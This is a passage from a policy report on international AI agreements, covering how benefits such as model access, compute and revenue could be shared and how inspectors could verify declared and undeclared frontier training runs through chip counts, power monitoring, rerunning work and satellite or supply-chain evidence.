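| Use of models through a service | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | Amount of use, and of which model | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, even if the provider monitors use |
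| Reserved compute | Cloud companies, governments or a common fund | Hours on a named type of chip | Yes in the cloud, hardly once a country owns the chips | Yes, if recipients can train large models |
| Shared research | The developer that gives up a secret | Poorly, by date or milestone | No | Yes, unless the subject is narrow |
| Training of experts | Governments, developers and universities | People still working at home years later | Only future places | Slowly |
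| A share of revenue | Shareholders, customers or taxpayers | Money paid against money due | Only future payments | Indirectly, since recipients can buy chips |

Access to a model through a service is easier to start sharing than computing power or revenue, and developers already sell it in most countries. A body would have to offer something better than the market does, such as a lower price, a guaranteed supply or a model that isn't on sale. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the American government could offer other states monitored use of unreleased models. The agreement would have to specify which model members get and how soon, because a developer could otherwise meet its obligation by supplying an old model.

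Price is a barrier to access. Dennis and colleagues note that in early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Developers could charge less there, as streaming companies do, although people in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37 percent of people were online in 2023, so even free accounts there would mostly go to people who are already better off.

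Reserved compute gives recipients more freedom because they can use it to train their own models, adapt existing ones or run public services. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered AI chips. Countries could pool chips in a shared facility, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. India plans to provide more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure and has proposed a platform called Maitri for sharing access, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

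A promise of chip-hours should specify the type of chip and provide for upgrades, because today's best chip will be ordinary in a few years. Cloud computing is safer for the provider, which can check roughly what recipients are doing and cut them off, while a recipient country is safer owning the chips. Either way, the computing power is of limited use without engineers, electricity and data.

Stafford and Trager's deal offers shared research, which is the hardest benefit to measure. They suggest handing over all research up to a certain date, or disclosing particular milestones on a schedule. Nobody can take back a training method once a country has learned it, so *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of the three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside technology transfer and redistribution. Methods for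 testing and confining models would be fairly safe to share, as would narrow tools for medicine or farming. The United States already shares data on satellite positions with China, because a collision in orbit would harm both.

The IAEA has long trained experts, but a body for AI would face much stronger competition from companies for the people it trained. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, and leading companies sometimes pay top researchers more than $1 million a year. A programme judged by its number of graduates could look successful even if they left to work for American developers. Paying for jobs in their home countries would help. Some of those jobs could be in the national offices that the body will need anyway to test models and check declarations.

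### The windfall clause and other ways to share revenue

Money is the most flexible offer because a government can spend it on what it needs most, which may be electricity rather than AI. The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues set out in 2019. A developer would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A trust or an international body would distribute the money.

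The promise is cheap to make because the developer will probably never have to pay. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so if the threshold were 1 percent of that, a developer would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1.2 trillion, several times the highest annual profit any company has ever made. The clause is therefore a kind of insurance against one company capturing a large part of the economy, but it can't fund the first years of an agreement, when governments are deciding whether to join.

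A developer might also back out of sharing revenue once the sums become large. OpenAI originally limited investors' returns and promised anything above the limit to its non-profit parent, but it dropped the limit when it reorganised in 2025. A clause in an enforceable contract would be harder to escape than a company's own rules.

Governments could instead tax developers and share the money with other countries. T20 South Africa, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, published principles for sharing the value of AI between countries through taxation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. The record of foreign aid is discouraging, however, since only five of 31 rich countries gave more than the UN target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

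A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would grow with the industry and with the disruption the industry causes. But the body's members would then profit from faster development, which would be a conflict of interest if the same body has to decide when to slow it down.

### What a 1 percent levy would buy

A 1 percent levy on a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly the scale of the largest developers in late 2026, would raise $500 million a year. Unlike a windfall clause, the levy would apply to a company that is still making a loss, though the company might recover some of the money by raising its prices. The table shows what the fund could buy if it spent the whole sum on one thing.

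| Purchase | Assumed price | What $500 million buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud compute | $2 per chip-hour | 250 million chip-hours, or about 28,500 chips running all year |
| Subscriptions to a leading model | $20 a month | 2.1 million people for a year |
| Training or employing experts | $50,000 a year each | 10,000 people for a year |

At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, the fund could pay for 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That is enough for three frontier runs of plausible size, and 360 times the limit that Scher and colleagues would set for a single run. A shared facility of this size would need strict rules about what members could train on it, or the levy would create a new frontier developer.

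The subscriptions would reach only 2.1 million people, while nearly 700 million live in extreme poverty. A developer could serve more people by supplying access at cost instead of at the retail price. If its cost were a tenth of the price, the same money would cover about 21 million people.

Divided equally among 100 countries, the levy would give each one $5 million, enough for about 285 chips. That wouldn't persuade a government to turn away a data centre worth billions. If five developers of the same size paid the levy, each country would get $25 million, which is still small. A levy at this rate would be better spent on one good shared facility, or on a few poor countries with particular needs, than on paying every country to sign.

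### Resistance from developers, and dependence on them

Developers and their investors have reasons to object. Developers need money for the next training run, and their directors generally have duties to shareholders that limit how much they can give away. Governments may take their side. The American government, for example, has threatened tariffs on countries that tax its technology companies' digital services.

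If every developer must pay, though, none falls behind its rivals by paying. Some forms of sharing are also good business, because subsidised users may later become paying customers. Between 2020 and 2023 the American export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. The sum was tiny, but it benefited both sides. Companies will also give up revenue for access to a market. Gomes notes that in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips in return for permission to sell them to China. The legality of that arrangement is disputed and none of the money went to poorer countries, but 15 percent is far more than the levy above.

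Recipients worry about dependence, because a health service that relies on a foreign model gives the supplier's government a way to put pressure on it. Dennis and colleagues also describe how a leading state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Few governments will think this far-fetched after the American order in June that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's advanced models.

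*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the G7 countries give enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. The IAEA has a similar arrangement for reactor fuel. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to load one large reactor, for members that can't buy fuel elsewhere and are in good standing with its inspectors. An AI body could hold spare compute and a copy of a capable model in the same way, but the stored model would attract thieves and, unlike uranium, would be out of date within months.

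A guarantee of access must also allow access to be withdrawn as a penalty. The body could make that decision instead of the supplier's government, so that a member would lose access only for breaking the agreed rules, not over a trade dispute. The American government would have to give up the power to stop its own companies' exports at will. Recipients can partly protect themselves by using several suppliers and training their own engineers.

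### When a free model is nearly as good

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the value of the access the body can offer. If access to the best closed model is worth 100 to a country and an open-weight model is worth 80, the body's offer adds only 20, and the country will refuse rules whose burden outweighs that gain. Threatening to withdraw access is equally weak, because the country could switch to the open-weight model and lose only 20. If open-weight models improve until they are worth 95, both the offer and the threat shrink to 5.

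Prices are falling too. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which Gomes cites, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this spread through the market from deliberate sharing. For translation, tutoring or routine office work, the market may soon provide most of what an international body could.

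The difference remains large for some tasks, including defence against attackers who use the newest models. But models that are unusually good at finding software weaknesses are also among the most dangerous to share. Providers could give access only to vetted defenders, which would help national security agencies more than the general public.

Free models also make compute more valuable. A country can download a model at no cost, but it still needs data centres to run a large one for millions of people, and far more compute to train its own. The body would therefore have more to offer countries by sharing chips than by sharing models. Chinese developers release many of the strongest open-weight models. If they keep doing so without conditions, countries joining a US-led agreement would have to accept inspections in return for models similar to those they could get from China for free.

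Including China might make it possible to limit such releases. The safety case for doing so is that users can cheaply strip out a downloaded model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. But the limit would be a serious loss for poorer countries. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists developing regions' chance to study and adapt frontier AI among the main benefits of open release. Gomes warns that restrictions without a good alternative would push people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers.

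In the example, a country that gave up future free models would exchange a secure 80 for 100 that could be taken away. If losing access would leave it with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks the chance of losing access is below 20 percent.

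## Checking the training runs that are declared

A country that accepts limits in return for access will want to know whether others are keeping to theirs. The simplest place to check is a data centre that everyone already knows about. Its owner declares which chips are on the site and what they have been used for, and inspectors gather evidence on whether the declaration is true and complete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) separates checking that the declared work was what the owner claims from checking that the chips did nothing else. The second is harder because the absence of a forbidden training run can't be observed directly. Most schemes therefore require the owner to account for everything the chips did, then check that the time left over is too short for a violation. Undeclared sites need different methods.

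### Declaring the chips and counting them

For each chip, the declaration would give a serial number, a location and a list of jobs. For each training run, it would cover the code, the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights (its parameters) saved during training. The owner can keep this material on its own machines and hand over only hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from the files. Nobody can work out a file from its hash, but changing the file changes the hash, so the owner can't rewrite its account after learning which parts the inspectors want to see.

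Inspectors then count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately, with cameras to make sure no chips leave the building. Later, chips might prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply can't have come from far away. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

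The site's total computation depends on four numbers:

compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, at 40 percent utilisation, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

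That is enough for about two and a half frontier runs of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inspectors can check the number of chips, the maker's data sheet and the calendar, but they mostly depend on the owner for the utilisation figure. If the owner declares 35 percent and the chips ran at 40, 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP go undeclared. Whether this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would make training illegal above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 10²⁴, the undeclared compute could hide 39 illegal runs, and the accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.3 percent to rule out even one. At 10²⁷, the whole data centre would need more than nine months to complete an illegal run, so fairly rough accounts would be enough.

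### Measuring what the chips are doing

Inspectors can rely less on the owner by taking measurements while the chips run. When people use a finished model, which engineers call inference, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, then update the parameters. These phases draw electric current in different patterns.

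Three experiments tested whether a monitor could detect the difference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings, taken once a second, that Nvidia's chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. These readings pass through software that the owner controls, so trusting them would require tamper-proof hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe, but trained the monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else.

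| Experiment | Chips tested | Main result | Hardest disguises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | Told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | Told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including five kinds of disguise | Did not test the disguise that worked best in the other two experiments |

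The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same run.

Kimpson's monitor, running continuously, detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, taking a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was busy for less than half an hour of it. If that rate held for 100,000 chips with a probe each, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. Kimpson and two colleagues have so far tried detecting training from a whole data centre's power use only in simulation.

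The monitor's reliability depends on the recording of permitted work it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on almost constantly while the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. When the recording contained some training, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made, and occasionally run some training themselves to check that the monitor raises an alarm. Even that test can mislead, because one monitor whose recording contained training still detected ordinary training and missed only disguised training.

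### Repeating a sample of the work

A probe that measures electrical current may show that a chip was training a model, but it can't show which model or on what data. To check those, inspectors can repeat some of the computation. The idea of policing large training runs this way goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model from Google DeepMind.

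In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software interrupts the work at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory and records a hash of the copy. The owner keeps the copies and a transcript of each training run, which includes its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Inspectors then rerun short segments of the training from one saved set of weights to check that the declared data and settings produce the next set.

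This works because the starting weights, the data and the settings almost completely determine the resulting weights. A single chip holds millions or billions of weights, and Shavit thinks it very unlikely that an owner could invent an innocent training history that produces the same ones. That assumption is plausible but unproven, and inspectors would still have to allow for small rounding differences between machines.

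They need to repeat surprisingly little. If a share p of the segments is false and inspectors repeat k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1 percent of segments are false, repeating 300 chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. The total number of segments makes almost no difference to this probability. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the example site would take up only about 0.3 percent of its compute, so a 95 percent chance of detecting it would require about 930 repeats.

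The formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 300 repeats give a 78 percent chance of exposing at least one false segment, and inspectors need about 600 to reach 95 percent. Inspectors also need their own computers. If the owner divided its 90 days of work into 100,000 equal segments, repeating 300 of them would take 1,000 chips of the same speed 27 days.

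Shavit estimated that in a worldwide system covering ten million chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspectors as the 10²⁵ limit. Shavit assumes that every chip can keep a secure log, but points out that hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 couldn't necessarily do so.

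After the measurements and repeats, the inspectors issue a finding. An anomaly on its own doesn't prove a violation. Kimpson's monitor, for instance, reacts to any undeclared work, including scientific calculations unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, where inspectors respond first by asking questions. The owner may have mislabelled a job or changed its plans. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the inspectors, they can repeat more segments and interview staff. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as would Baker and colleagues.

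A useful finding would include how much compute remains unexplained. At the example site, 2 percent is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for one run of 10²⁵ but enough for six runs of 10²⁴.

### How much of this exists

Shavit presented the 2023 design as a list of problems to solve. Scher and Thiergart reviewed the options a year later and concluded that most needed years of research, though physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, described six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research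 is done.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It proposes a "digital perimeter" that would record the traffic of a whole group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for a similar idea, a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and hash everything that passes through. The owner of a secretly trained model would struggle to get it out unnoticed, although the device wouldn't directly stop the training run.

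Other proposals would build guarantees into the chips or attach them alongside. One design, FlexHEG, adds a secure processor that can save copies of an AI chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The hardware sits inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A more ambitious idea is a lock that lets a large run start only after several governments have approved it cryptographically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists and that nobody has settled what happens if one of the governments doesn't answer.

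| Method | State of readiness in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now, given access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Possible now, with unknown effectiveness |
| Current sensors | Tested on single chips |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Detailed design, with parts under development |
| Repeating declared work | Pilot system on one rack under construction |
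| Joint approval of training runs | No prototype |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that also hosted the H200s for Kimpson's and Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the start-up Lucid Computing is running a second test site, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's account gives no results from either project. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July said that the tools for a deliberate slowdown were not yet available (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and testing equipment in a friendly laboratory is still very different from checking a rival's data centre.

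### Reinforcement learning and runs over several sites

Even a reliable detector of training would miss much of the computation developers now use to improve models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts involves the same kind of computation as answering customers. If it took four fifths of the compute (an invented figure), the detector would detect only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

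Inspectors would therefore have to find out where a model's answers go. Records of outgoing traffic would help, since answers to customers leave the building and practice attempts can stay inside. But the output of AI agents doing the company's own research, which may be legal, can also stay inside. The experiments don't yet cover this problem well, as none of the training methods that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was reinforcement learning. The rules have a similar gap, since only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* sets a numerical limit, 10²³ FLOP, on training after a model's main run.

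A developer can also spread a run over several sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of the 100,000-chip data centre, but each would account for only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so every site would look legal under a limit of 10²⁶. Inspectors would have to add up the parts, which might be in different countries and have different owners. This is a good reason to keep the declarations in one international register. Shavit suggests treating all the owners in the world as a single owner for this purpose.

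Scher and Thiergart would slow such runs by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but an outside connection only just wide enough for text. Chips that share a training run have to exchange updates, and a full update for a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each is two terabytes. If each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, a connection just wide enough for those tokens would take 45 days to send one update.

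Cankaya and colleagues note that online services typically add about 200 bytes of packaging data to every token. A connection with enough bandwidth for this extra data could send the update in 21 hours. Developers are also learning to compress updates and to exchange them less often. A site that only produces attempts for reinforcement learning mostly sends out text, so the limit would hardly slow it down.

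### Knowing the compute is not knowing the danger

Even if inspectors could prove that a model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, they would not know whether it could help someone attack a power grid. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with a technical rule is separate from showing that the rule addresses the danger. Compute is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but inspectors have to evaluate those models to find out whether they are dangerous.

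A model's owner could submit a weaker or better-behaved model for evaluation than the one it uses. To detect this, inspectors can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights in service. Some chips have a protected mode, called confidential computing, in which two parties can run a program that both have approved without either seeing the other's data. A government could then test a foreign model without obtaining a copy, and the developer wouldn't see the test questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand a state's best hackers, and that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

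### Why rivals refuse thorough inspection

Scher and Thiergart's advice to make up for missing technology with more access would solve many of these problems if owners agreed to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give a reason owners might not. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is so rare, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors may also learn things that help their own government win a war or an arms race.

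In their model, state A monitors state B, which may try to arm in secret. In each period, B's effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it doesn't, A detects it with probability τ. The effort costs B an amount k, and success would gain it G compared with being caught and punished. The deal saves the two sides S in total, and A can offer B up to that much for complying. Leaving out discounting from one period to the next, B can be trusted to comply only if

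[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1. If B's effort has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, A must detect at least 31 percent of attempts. If the chance is 40 percent, A must detect at least 92 percent. A therefore has to monitor much more closely when B can cheat faster, and a large enough data centre can finish a forbidden AI training run in weeks or even hours.

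B's security limits how much monitoring it can accept. If monitoring reveals too much, A may do better by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose B can safely allow only as much access as A needs to detect 60 percent of attempts. A deal is then possible in the slower case, but in the faster case no level of access satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

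Their clearest case is Iraq. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein's government still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were, and the great powers managed to limit mainly large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements, including SALT I, also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

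Officials in all three periods clearly worried about what inspectors might learn. It is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons may also use complaints about spies as a pretext. The theory does explain why states sometimes accepted inspections when they thought the risk of exposure was small, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

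According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is mild when the thing to be limited is large, slow to produce and easy to tell from civilian goods, and severe when that thing is kept close to other secrets. AI has features of both cases. A frontier data centre is large and its chips are easy to count, but forbidden training looks much like permitted training and runs on the same chips that hold the owner's most valuable secrets.

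The weights are the most sensitive. A trillion-parameter model's weights fit on a few ordinary disks, and anyone who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the training run. The training transcript is almost as sensitive, because it contains the data and settings. Whoever leads in AI has more to lose from exposure, so American companies might resist the most thorough checks even if their government wanted a deal. Scher and colleagues propose a strict treaty that would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, and they list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

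### Checking without seeing the model

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, such tools would raise the chance of detecting a violation without giving the monitoring side anything else it could use.

Hashes do this for the declaration, but inspectors eventually have to compare a hash with the real data. Most designs would make the comparison in a separate, closed cluster that both sides guard. The owner brings the data, and the cluster repeats the segment and outputs only a yes or no. Both sides must be sure that the machines contain no hidden transmitter and keep nothing in memory afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think such a cluster would be hard to achieve.

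Countries would also find it difficult to agree on who makes the equipment. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a monitoring chip from a company in the other country. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single inspection technique can rule out sabotage of a chip by a highly capable opponent. Their own device does not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter copies the signal to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that they receive only the hashes. The design still needs guards around the building to stop the owner from running another cable, and the owner must store everything it may later need to produce.

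External sensors look less intrusive, but one that can recognise training may also pick up other information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out the design of a neural network and even its weights. In their own tests, they measured the current ten million times a second, but their detector worked almost as well using only one in every 256 of those measurements. The parties could therefore agree on a sensor too slow to reveal much else, although someone would first have to show that the slower signal is safe.

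The remedies are most convincing for the checks that already reveal the least. An owner who allows chip counts and slow sensors reveals little beyond the size of its site and how busy it is. Those checks may be nearly enough for a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP, but a limit of 10²⁴ requires accounts accurate to a fraction of a percent. Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements alone leave a lot of room for hidden computation, but that this room shrinks sharply once inspectors can also rerun the declared work. A strict limit therefore depends most on the shared cluster, which so far exists only as plans and pilots.

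## Finding training runs that are not declared

Every check on declared work starts with a site that somebody has told the inspectors about. A government that wanted to break a strict limit might use chips it had not declared. To detect the training run, the body would have to rely on other evidence, such as sales records, satellite pictures, electricity use, intelligence reports and the accounts of people who worked on the project.

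The amount of hidden hardware that matters depends on the limit. The table uses the same speed per chip as the earlier examples, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 11 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 weeks | 9.5 months |

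With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors need to find only very large sites, but at 10²⁴ FLOP they have to find sites of a thousand chips or fewer. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get stricter.

### The paper trail

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore register each chip before it is sold.

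*The Closing Window* (2026) judges tracking new chips to be considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. If every new chip were registered, the hidden stock could never grow beyond the chips that existed when the agreement began, and those would gradually become obsolete. The hidden stock could grow if someone found a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, but *The Closing Window* treats that possibility as speculative.

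To find chips already in use, investigators can use company accounts, sales records and customs data. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a public database that combines customs and production figures to estimate which countries hold AI chips. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

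*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after further work. That is ten times as many as a five-week frontier run needs, but chips missing from the records have not necessarily been gathered in one place.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, is optimistic that records can help find undeclared training runs. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he points out that a business which buys $10 million of computers will tell the tax office, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. A secret state laboratory has no such incentive, but its suppliers may still have records. These suppliers include more than chip makers, because data centres also need many other specialised components, as Baker and colleagues note.

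### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Records are much less reliable once a chip has left the country where it was sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were used together, they could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 25 days, although they probably went to many different buyers.

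Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips were probably being smuggled, PBS News reported. *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, calls it absurd to claim that the country's AI industry depends on smuggled chips. It points to public tenders, including one in which China Telecom sought about 5,248 AI servers. Tenders are useful evidence of what companies buy openly, but they can't rule out secret purchases.

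Smuggling probably matters more for a strict limit on training compute than for the overall AI race. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable fast memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But a few thousand smuggled chips are enough to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within days.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) divide the problem into three questions: where an exported chip is, who is using it, and for what. They look for checks that could be ready in about a year. The American agency that enforces the export rules has limited resources, so they favour existing technology and checks that private companies can carry out alongside the agency. They think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

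Developers can rent chips in other countries, so an accurate record of a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese developers have rented American chips in foreign data centres without having to import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing such policies requires a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies verify who is renting their chips. An international body would need those customer records as well as a map of data centres to identify who is responsible for a training run.

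### Buildings and power

Analysts can learn a lot about a data centre from satellite pictures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

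Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how analysts estimated the number of chips at a data centre. They counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electricity use. They roughly checked this estimate against the capacity of the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). To estimate the number of chips, they also needed Huawei's sales figures, which suggested about 113,000, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s.

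Epoch's analysts couldn't have got that last number from the pictures. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing with the same electricity, so an identical building full of them would be equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. Huawei had also announced the site, so the analysts knew where to look.

Finding a site that nobody has announced is harder. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count covers more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Horinger accounts for only about 1 percent of that, so the uncertainty in the total could easily hide a second site of the same size.

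*How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a program looked for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed every one below that. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. The test used few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better with their own images. But even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their owners tried to hide them.

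If the power company cooperates, electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A 2023 study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could realistically visit only the group above 10 megawatts.

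### Spies and insiders

Even a perfect picture of a building doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find out by intercepting messages or recruiting people inside a project. In 2009 the American, British and French governments revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant near Qom, which their agencies had been watching for years.

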